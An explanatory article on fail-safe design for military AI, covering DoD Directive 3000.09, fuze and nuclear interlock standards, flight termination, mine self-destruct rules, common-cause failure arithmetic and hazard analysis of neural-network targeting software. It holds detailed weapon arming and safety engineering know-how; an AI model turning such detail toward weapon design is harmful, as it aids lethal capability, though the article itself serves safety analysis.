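# Fail-safe design and safety engineering for military AI, and the US Defense Department's research on reliability

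## What counts as a failure and as a safe state in a weapon

Fail-safe design means arranging a system so that a failure inside it leaves the whole in a state of acceptable risk. In a train's air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.

Armed forces use machine-learned software in weapons, where it recognizes, tracks and sometimes chooses targets, and in systems that help commanders decide what to strike. Safety engineering is harder for this software because much of its behavior comes from training data, so engineers cannot work it out from a specification, and because enemies have every reason to make it fail. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine and that automatic target recognition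 has become routine there.

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has published rules and engineering guidance on how its weapons should behave when something fails. It is less clear how much AI those weapons contain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for Congress from early 2026, there is no public sign that the DoD runs a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to allow that use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough" for it, although reliability and safety are different properties.

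### Hazard, mishap, risk and reliability

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook for engineers who build drones and other crewless vehicles, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Such a condition is called a hazard, and a mishap is the harmful event that can result. For example, a live round in a rifle's chamber is a hazard that could lead to a mishap such as a shot through the barracks wall. Risk combines a mishap's severity and likelihood, so engineers can reduce it by making the shot less likely or by keeping people away from the wall.

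The guide's five example mishaps are abnormal operation, inadvertent firing, firing on unintended targets, damage to the system from its own weapon, and collision. Of these, only firing on an unintended target can happen while every component works, a difference that matters for AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. What counts as a failure therefore depends on the requirement. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that from the early 1990s it could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator's help. Suppose a munition of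 this type is required to hit any radar that transmits in a certain frequency band, and it succeeds in 999 of 1,000 trials. If it were sent to a region where a civilian airport's radar transmits in the same band, it would destroy that radar with 99.9 percent reliability. This would not count as a failure under the memorandum's definition, because every part would be working and the requirement doesn't exclude civilian radars.

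The reverse also occurs. A munition with a dead battery is wholly unreliable and, as long as it lies in its crate, harms nobody.

Two related terms in the White House memorandum help show what is missing from the radar example. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. More robustness would make the munition worse, since it would then hit the airport in bad weather too. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them. That would help if someone were watching and could still reach the weapon.

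### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when it fails. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, usually because a spare component takes over. An airliner's flight controls have to work this way because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. Degraded operation lies between the two, with the system working at reduced function or accuracy. A drone that loses satellite navigation may fly home on its internal sensors, though the error in its estimated position will grow, and its designers may decide that it must not release a weapon in that condition.

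A weapon that can continue its mission after a failure is not necessarily safe. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target the operator had already selected even after the data link dropped. Those versions were fail-operational with respect to the link, but whether they were also fail-safe depended on what had happened around the target since the operator last saw it. If a bus had pulled up beside the targeted vehicle, the munition's ability to continue the attack would endanger the people on the bus.

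### Why the safe state changes with the mode

The Department of Defense guide defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its operational mode and environment. A state is a condition of the machine as its designers see it, such as armed or disarmed, and a mode is the task under way, such as maintenance, transit or attack. The guide gives the example of "weapons armed," a state that is unsafe during logistics and before deployment but safe, "except to the enemy," during an engagement.

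Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the weapon's mode. A safety analysis has to judge the risk of each combination of state and mode, and the risk of moving from one combination to another. One of the guide's design precepts is that a system should go to a preconfigured safe state after a safety-significant failure. Designers must therefore choose a safe state for every mode long before any failure, and the weapon needs a reliable way of detecting which mode it is in. If a drone registers "attack" while it is still over its own troops, it will respond to a failure with a procedure meant for a different situation.

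The safe state for a loitering munition is usually to stop its attack. If its camera fails while it circles, it can give up the attack, disarm and come down on empty ground. The munition is lost and the target survives. Stopping can also cause harm, since troops under fire may have asked for that strike, and a munition that fails to disarm becomes unexploded ordnance wherever it lands. But most commanders would accept those risks rather than let it attack blind.

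A missile defense battery cannot always be made safe by shutting it down. If it shuts down when an incoming missile is thirty seconds from a barracks, the missile will land and kill the people the battery is meant to protect. But firing on bad data could bring down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The battery therefore needs fail-operational features, such as a second radar or a simpler mode that the crew can run by hand. Its safe state also depends on the circumstances. If the same battery is beside a busy civilian air route and no attack is expected, the safe response to a fault is to hold fire.

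### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

This contrast reflects two kinds of error. A weapon can fire at something it should have left alone, or fail to fire at something it should have hit. With any given sensor and software, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

If a system gives each object a score for how much it resembles a target and fires when the score passes a threshold, raising the threshold reduces wrongful shots but makes the system miss more targets. Suppose harmless objects score 0 on average and real targets score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1, the system fires at about 16 percent of harmless objects and misses about 16 percent of targets. At 2, it fires at 2.3 percent of harmless objects but misses half the targets. At 3, it fires at roughly one harmless object in 740 and misses 84 percent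 of targets.

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers must separate the two curves with better sensors, better software or more time to look. If targets scored 4 on average instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would keep both error rates at 2.3 percent.

Where the threshold belongs depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the object is a genuine target, F the harm from firing wrongly and M the harm from failing to fire. The expected harm of firing is (1 − p) × F, and the expected harm of holding fire is p × M. Firing does less expected harm when

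p > F / (F + M).

If a wrongful strike by a loitering munition is 99 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the munition should attack only when p, the probability that the target is hostile, exceeds 0.99. If a missile that gets through an air-defense battery is nine times as bad as a wrongful interception, the battery should fire whenever p exceeds 0.1. If both weapons use the same classifier and it puts p between those two thresholds, the battery should fire and the munition should not.

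The formula clarifies the structure of the choice but cannot determine the right decision. No commander has numerical values for F and M, which change from hour to hour, and the law of war forbids some shots regardless of the formula's result.

### The text of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's policy on these matters is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a further update. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. It does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although many people believe it does.

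| Category | Who selects the target | The operator's role after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific target group | Varies; a "fire and forget" missile needs no further input |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous weapons | The weapon | The definition guarantees none |

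Under the Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritize potential targets and control when it fires, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. These missiles depend partly on tactics as a safeguard. Crews fire them so that the chosen targets are probably the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on.

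A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a general class of target or a model of tank. Even such a group can change before the weapon arrives. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful whether an operator selected those targets in any meaningful sense.

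Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on intention as well as engineering, because the term means a weapon "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. According to Just Security, the drones could be autonomous weapons but are used in practice as semi-autonomous ones. This is a concern for safety engineers because, if only a setting or a standing order separates the two categories, an error in either can move the weapon from one category to the other.

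The definition of failure in the Department of Defense directive is broad. It covers any actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended function, and any inability to perform as intended or designed. Malfunctions and software coding errors make up only a small part of the list of causes. The rest include:

- human error and faulty interaction between people and machine
- degraded communications
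- cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain
- jamming, spoofing (false signals that deceive a sensor), decoys and other countermeasures
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated

Destroying the airport radar is a failure by this definition because no commander intended it, even though it would have counted as a hit in a reliability test.

The policy aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the first directive appeared, referred to force "resulting in damage" to such people or objects. The 2023 text drops that condition, so on a plain reading, a shot at a friendly vehicle now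 counts even if it misses.

The 2023 text of the DoD's directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which does not mean "never engaging targets." A weapon that achieves safety by doing nothing therefore does not comply. The directive sets no figure for what is acceptable, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

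### What designers have to build

Every weapon the directive covers must allow the people in charge of it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. Operators also need a readily understandable interface, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The hardware and software need safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement.

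The most concrete duty in the Department of Defense directive is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This is the closest thing to a fail-safe rule in the directive, and it suits loitering munitions well. If a munition cannot stay within its limits and has lost its radio link, it cannot get operator input, so the policy requires it to end the attack.

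Requiring a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator when it crosses a limit has two weak points. First, the weapon must be able to detect that it has crossed the limit. A drone that takes its position from spoofed satellite signals may register that it is inside its assigned area while it attacks a village outside. Second, for a missile defense battery, ending an engagement is the dangerous choice, and asking an operator takes seconds that the crew may not have. Commanders can reduce the second problem by setting wide limits in advance, but wide limits also constrain the weapon less.

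Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements.

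### Weapons and command tools

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes command tools, which are software that fuses intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for a commander without itself releasing a weapon. The distinction makes engineering sense because a weapon can do harm directly, and engineers can put a physical barrier between its software and its warhead. A command tool has no such place for a barrier, since it does harm only through the person or machine that acts on its output.

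Command tools also fail differently from weapons. When a command tool goes blank, the staff notice and fall back on slower methods, which is often an acceptable state. When it returns plausible coordinates for the wrong building, the staff see no sign of a fault. The error leads to a mishap only after someone approves the strike, and the weapon itself may work perfectly.

People disagree about whether policy should keep the two apart. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the DoD extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the DoD had used many such systems to plan strikes in the 2026 war with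 Iran, and that it is almost impossible to understand how they reach a decision.

CSIS instead proposes to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets, through the munitions it commands, without further human intervention. Taken literally, that definition would exclude a tool that needs an officer's approval for every proposal, because the approval is an intervention. But the paper also extends the directive's scope to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include such a tool. The House wording addresses advisory tools more directly, because its test is the software's influence over the decision, whether or not a person makes it.

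## Barriers that stop a weapon from firing by accident

Physical barriers between a weapon's controls and its explosive are much older than software. Engineers assume that the controller will send the worst possible signal at the worst possible moment, and they design the hardware so that the explosive still does not go off. Each barrier is an interlock, which blocks a hazardous action until a separate condition is met. This approach suits AI because engineers do not need to know how the controller arrives at its signals.

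### How a fuze stays safe

A fuze sets off a munition's warhead, but it also has to keep the warhead from exploding in the depot, on the truck and in the gun barrel. A trigger signal will set off the warhead only when the fuze is armed, meaning that all its safety features have released.

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally, according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024). Fuzes of the Second World War added a second, independent condition for arming. Redington attributes most of the rules introduced since then to the deaths of soldiers and civilians.

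The DoD's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. Each feature must unlock in response to a different physical condition of launch, and at least one of those conditions must arise after the munition starts to move. An artillery shell, for example, accelerates violently in the barrel and spins rapidly as it leaves. A crate that falls off a truck jolts the shell but doesn't spin it, so the feature that unlocks with spin still prevents arming.

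Army reviewers interpret "independent" strictly. Janow explains in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board* that the failure or subversion of one feature must not affect the other. The two must also respond to different physical conditions, and velocity and acceleration do not count as different.

A fuze must also delay arming until the munition is far enough from the people who launched it. Janow defines this safe separation distance as the distance at which, if the munition explodes, the crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin.

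The standard sets numerical limits for each phase. The text of *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition, and Redington's summary of the current one give the same figures for munitions fired from a tube:

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze sets off the warhead too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
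| From the tube to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits on arming loosen as the launch proceeds. The first row covers years of storage and transport, often with people nearby, while the last covers only a short part of the flight. Early arming is also less serious than early detonation, because an armed fuze still needs a trigger signal to do harm.

Engineers check a design against these limits with a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. When failures A and B are independent, the probability of an accident that requires both is A × B. If either failure is enough, the probability is A + B − (A × B). Many analysts leave out the last term, which makes little difference when A and B are small, but the error grows at higher values. In Redington's example, three people each toss a coin, and simple addition gives a 150 percent chance of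 at least one head, when the correct figure is 87.5 percent.

Army reviewers put the failure probability of software at around 100 percent. This worst-case assumption lets an analyst skip the inside of a program that is too complex to analyze, provided that a simple barrier stands between the program and the explosive. If the software is certain to send a false trigger signal, and the barrier wrongly lets it through once in a million times, the risk is 1 × 1/1,000,000. Because the barrier provides all of the safety in this calculation, a neural network could replace the conventional trigger software without changing the result.

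Such calculations are only as reliable as their inputs. Redington recommends using conservative engineering judgment to estimate failure probabilities, and thinks any analysis that depends on figures below one in a trillion has missed the point. After 40 years in the field, Redington also warns that most unexpected failures involve people. In one case, certified components failed because someone had marked the word "pass" on them.

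### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must meet a stricter version of the same requirement. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. In normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the enabling signals arrive must not exceed one in a million.

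Barriers that respond only to the physical conditions of launch are not enough to meet these limits. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs separated from it. One came down under its parachute, the other broke apart on the ground, and neither exploded. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, concludes from the accident that an accidental drop creates essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one. A bomb whose barriers opened only in response to falling could therefore arm itself in a crash.

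Donnell adds that early designers had relied on untested assumptions about accidents, for example that soldered joints would open or that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. Later tests found that components behaved unpredictably, and that some short circuits could lead to more dangerous faults. From the late 1960s, designers developed an approach with three principles:

- **Isolation.** A barrier encloses the parts essential for a nuclear detonation and keeps electrical energy away from them.
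- **Incompatibility.** The switches in that barrier, known as stronglinks, open only for a complex pattern of pulses that lightning, static or a damaged circuit is extremely unlikely to produce.
- **Inoperability.** A severe enough fire or impact will eventually destroy any barrier. Another essential part, the weaklink, therefore fails at a lower level of stress and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

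The Department of Defense handbook adds independence as a fourth principle. Modern requirements call for two independent stronglinks, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the other. One opens only when it receives a signal of human intent, and the other only when the weapon follows the trajectory it would in real use. A person must enter the intent signal, and the weapon cannot store it. This rule bars an AI model from supplying the signal, however accurate the model is.

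As long as the weaklink fails before the barrier does, the weapon is safe in any accident, including one that nobody foresaw. Donnell calls this assured safety. Designers get this order of failure right by relying on basic properties of materials, such as melting temperature. They cannot establish it by testing alone, because the tests destroy the hardware and the range of possible accidents is too wide. A learned model has no comparable property that engineers could use to predict how it will fail.

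Adding barriers to meet the "never" half of the requirement makes the "always" half harder to meet. Each barrier lowers the risk that the weapon will fire when it shouldn't, but it is also one more part that has to open when the weapon is needed. If two independent barriers each open correctly 999 times in 1,000, both will open about 998 times in 1,000.

### Devices that end a weapon's life

Barriers keep a weapon from becoming dangerous too early, while other devices end the danger after launch. On test ranges, a flight termination system stops a missile or drone that has gone astray. It may cut the engine, break up the vehicle, or move an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide.

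The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a common rulebook for US test ranges, requires a flight termination system to have a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. No single failure may disable the system, and designers must place its duplicate parts as far apart as they can. It must also keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails. Range safety staff control it, so they decide whether to destroy a prototype, rather than a developer who is eager to save it.

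A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high for a fuze in storage, but it is more tolerable for a flight termination system, which is needed only when a flight has already gone wrong. If 1 test flight in 100 went astray and the termination system failed independently once in 1,000 uses, about 1 flight in 100,000 would go astray and not be terminated. Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes. The Range Commanders Council instead accepts compliance with its rules on design, component testing and pre-flight checks.

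A flight termination system suits experiments with learned controllers because it does not depend on why the aircraft has left its course. But an automatic version is not fully independent if it takes its position from the same satellite signals as the drone's autopilot. If those signals were spoofed, both systems could place the drone inside the range while it flew toward a town. The standard applies only on test ranges, and only when safety officials decide that a vehicle needs such a system, so it gives no protection in combat.

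Mines remain dangerous after the fighting has moved on. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits how long some of them may work. The United Nations' status record for the treaty, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties and says it entered into force in December 1998.

The treaty requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. The first is automatic self-destruction, which at most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to do within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, at most 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still function after 120 days.

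If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, self-deactivation has to disable at least 99 percent of the remaining mines. Self-deactivation is more dependable because a battery goes flat by itself, whereas a timer has to work to blow up the mine. Sharing one battery between the self-destruct timer and the firing circuit can even help, because a dead battery that stops the timer also disables the mine.

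The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines unless they are inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. The treaty requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible," and it does not cover anti-ship mines.

A loitering munition that aborts its attack and lands intact can leave behind a danger similar to a mine, although the treaty does not class it as a mine while it is in the air. The fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, addresses part of this risk by requiring that an electrically fired fuze be able to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes after its arming life ends or the fuze fails. Once drained, the fuze no longer holds the energy to set off the explosive, which remains in the munition.

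### When two barriers share a cause

Adding a second barrier makes an accidental firing less likely because, if the barriers fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. If each fails once in every 1,000 times it has to hold, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 times, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several safeguards that engineers had assumed to be independent. A fire could weaken both locks in a fuze, or a supplier could deliver a bad batch of a part that both contain. A simple way to allow for this is to split each barrier's failures into those that have a shared cause, which defeat both barriers at once, and those that do not. If p is the failure probability of each barrier and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

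P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 0.001 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times one in a million. Shared causes account for nearly all of it, although they cause only a twentieth of each barrier's failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
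| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A third barrier of the same kind would barely help. With three independent barriers, the risk would be one in a billion, but if the shared causes defeated all three, it would stay at about 5 in 100,000. Making each of the two original barriers ten times more reliable would reduce the risk only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their failures were independent. Finding and removing the shared causes is usually more effective. Under one design precept in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, engineers should minimize common-cause failures that lead to high or serious risks.

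### One AI model behind both barriers

Suppose a loitering munition has two electronic barriers. The first opens when the munition has flown clear of its launch crew, and the second opens when it has reached its assigned area. A single AI model estimates the munition's position from camera images and navigation data, and that estimate determines when both barriers open. One wrong estimate could then open both barriers while the munition is still above the crew.

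This is the bottom row of the table. If the model makes such an error once in 1,000 flights, both barriers open wrongly at the same rate, however well the switches work. A third or fourth barrier connected to the same model would add no protection. Under the Army's convention of assuming that software fails about 100 percent of the time, the two barriers would not count as reducing the risk.

Fuze engineers faced this problem with guidance computers before AI raised it again. Janow advises that a guidance computer may pass raw sensor data to the fuze as long as it does not modify them. A computer that processes the data becomes safety critical, and certifying it is "expensive and cumbersome." In electronic fuzes, no single signal may enable more than one of the static switches that hold back the firing energy. The review board also prefers physical conditions to events inside the munition,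 and Janow lists a "good guidance" signal as one such event. An AI model's report that the flight is going well would be the same type of signal.

Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, presents a similar case, a proposed design in which a munition's guidance processor confirms to the fuze that it has sensed the acceleration of launch. Lalbahadur asks why this is not a valid condition for arming. One of the possible answers is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. Lalbahadur also notes that the 2017 revision of the fuze standard added a section on logic devices and a definition of common-cause failure.

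Giving each barrier its own AI model would help less than it might seem to, because two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and two that use the same camera will both lose their view in fog. An enemy can also look for a deception that works on both models, so subversion belongs in Janow's definition of independence alongside failure.

A better arrangement keeps AI out of the barriers and lets it act only after they have opened. Some air-bursting munitions, which may have to fly over friendly troops and explode at a precise point behind an enemy's cover, already work in a similar way. In the design Janow prefers, the physical conditions of launch first enable the fuze, and a command then arms it at the point of burst. If an AI model supplied that command, an early error could not set off the round in the barrel, because the fuze would not yet be enabled. An error later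 in the flight could still make the round burst in the wrong place.

Small drones make this separation harder. A fuze can easily detect the violent launch of a shell, but a drone that rises gently on its propellers gives it few distinctive conditions to detect. Designers may then be tempted to let the flight software confirm the launch. When a second physical condition is hard to sense, Janow allows designers to use an event instead if further logic guards it, such as a time window in which the event must occur. But if the AI model controls both the event and the window, the barrier is no longer independent of the model. The DoD's safety standard also requires engineers to analyze and test software more thoroughly the more control it has over a hazard.

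### A correctly armed shot at the wrong object

Even perfect barriers against accidental firing don't prevent a weapon from hitting the wrong target. They respond to conditions such as acceleration, distance from the crew or a signal of human intent, which don't identify what the weapon is about to hit. For example, a radar-hunting munition can launch normally, arm at the correct distance and still destroy a civilian airport's radar.

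The numerical limits have the same gap, because they don't measure whether the eventual target is the right one. The fuze standard's limits cover failures up to the point of safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. The nuclear limits cover the time before the weapon receives its signals.

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide has one precept to "prevent" unintended release or firing and a separate one only to "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target. The department's earlier *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) describes a weapon that, without direct human control, reaches a target that is no longer hostile. A person might have noticed the change and held fire, but a fuze cannot detect it.

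If an independent position sensor keeps the fuze from arming outside a set area, a wrong choice of target cannot cause an explosion beyond that area. Inside the area, safety depends on how well the software or its operator recognizes targets. Suppose a fuze arms too early once in a million launches and the software chooses the wrong object once in 100. Wrong choices would then be 10,000 times as common as early armings, and adding another barrier to the fuze would not reduce the number of wrong choices.

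## Hazard analysis when the software has learned its behaviour

Because a fuze cannot stop a weapon from hitting the wrong object, engineers need a way to decide how thoroughly to examine the software that picks the target. The Department of Defense's method is in its safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), which covers every kind of military system from design to disposal. The method suits programs that people wrote line by line, but its most demanding step may be impossible for a neural network, whose behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training.

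### From a hazard to a criticality index

Engineers begin by listing the hazards in the hardware, the software and the way people will use them. Suppose a loitering munition circles an assigned area while a neural network searches its camera images for military trucks. When the network finds one, the munition dives at it without human approval. One hazard is that the network may label a bus full of civilians as a military truck while the munition is armed, and the mishap would be a strike on the bus.

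Next, engineers rate the severity of the mishap as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough for the top rating. A lethal weapon that hits the wrong people will therefore almost always cause a catastrophic mishap, whether it kills one person or forty.

For a mechanical part, engineers would next estimate how likely the mishap is. On the standard's example scale, a catastrophic mishap is a high risk if its probability is at least 1 in 1,000, a serious risk if it is between that and 1 in a million, and a medium risk at any lower probability. Engineers can remove it from the ranking only by eliminating the hazard, and training and warnings don't count as elimination.

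Engineers following the standard assign software a software control category based on how much control it has over the hazard. The standard does not rely on probability for software, because past data cannot show how often a particular software function will fail.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect an error and step in safely |
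| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent protections against each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
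| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information |

The first two names resemble those in Directive 3000.09 but mean something else. A homing missile is semi-autonomous under the directive if an operator chose its target. Its guidance software could still be in category 1 under the safety standard if nothing can correct an error after launch.

Severity and control category together give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

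| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index measures how much checking the software needs, and a low number means more work. The required work is the level of rigor:

| Index | Level of rigor | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
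|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | The same without the code analysis | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Nobody can stop the munition's dive at the bus, so its network is in category 1 and has an index of 1. An independent device with enough time to stop the dive would move the network to category 2 but leave the index at 1. The network would have to be in category 3 to have an index of 2, which does not require the code analysis.

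A program that skips some of this work may still go ahead with its weapon, but the program manager must decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or ask a senior official to formally accept the risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must also agree.

If the program does the work and finds a defect, an appendix to the standard suggests rating the risk by how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent the defect from causing a catastrophic mishap. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two, and low with three.

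### Code analysis of a trained network

The Navy engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) examined how well this process works for AI in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They found no gap in the early steps, since engineers can rate severity, control and criticality without knowing whether a function uses AI. Problems begin with the code analysis that an index of 1 requires.

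That analysis usually includes a test method called modified condition/decision coverage, in which engineers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a conventional program releases a weapon only if it is armed, inside its area and cleared by an operator. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions hold, and in each of the others a different condition fails. Engineers who have run these tests know how the program makes that decision.

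A neural network's code contains few decisions of this type. It mostly multiplies and adds, and the same code would run whether the network had learned to recognize trucks or buses. Engineers could check every line and still not know which images would lead to an attack. They also cannot test every image, because even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full level of rigor would "likely be impossible" for an AI function that could cause a catastrophe.

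The Department of Defense's 2021 guide to crewless systems, published three months later, largely agrees. It says the existing tasks are sufficient for now but will probably become insufficient as autonomous software grows more complex. Engineers might then be unable to certify the software or the weapon that contains it. But the guide also says that using AI "does not lessen" the rigor required, so a program could have a duty that it has no known way to fulfill.

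An index of 2 only partly solves this, because engineers must still analyze the software's design. The Navy study lists as an open question what such an analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. A review of the training data and the type of network may reveal an obvious weakness, such as a lack of buses in the training images, but engineers cannot use it to predict how the network will label a new image.

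### Two robots and a hazardous package

To try out the process, the Navy engineers invented a system in which two robots each carry a package to the same person. Trucks take the robots part of the way. The robots then walk, using satellite navigation to follow a route that an AI planner has chosen. Near the recipient, a neural network takes over steering and looks for the person's side profile in color and infrared images.

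The packages are dangerous, so handing one to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The streets are busy, it may be raining, and some passersby resemble the recipient. The two robots must also arrive together, because if one is late, the recipient will leave and it may give its package to someone else. The case looks much like two missiles that have to strike one target at the same moment. The engineers based the design on real naval research, and they call the image-recognition function a "seeker," the usual word for a missile's homing sensor.

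The robots' network learned mainly from synthetic images with synthetic backgrounds, so it might not recognize a real person on a real street. Engineers can record this uncertainty in the hazard analysis but cannot resolve it there. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore add several checks to the usual procedure. Engineers first establish whether a function counts as AI, meaning that its developers built it from approximate data or from a sample of the cases it will have to handle. They then ask whether conventional code could do the job, why the function needs autonomy, and what would happen if its input data were corrupted.

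These are sensible questions, and the first may be the most useful because it can keep engineers from using a network for a function that does not need one. But the study offers little evidence that the checks make a system safer. The engineers had designed the AI functions but were still building them, so they had no accident rates to compare.

### Taking authority away from the network

Since engineers cannot fully analyze the network, the Navy study recommends giving it less control. If a person or a conventional device can check the network's decisions, the function may qualify for category 3. For a catastrophic hazard, that changes the index from 1 to 2 and removes the need for code analysis.

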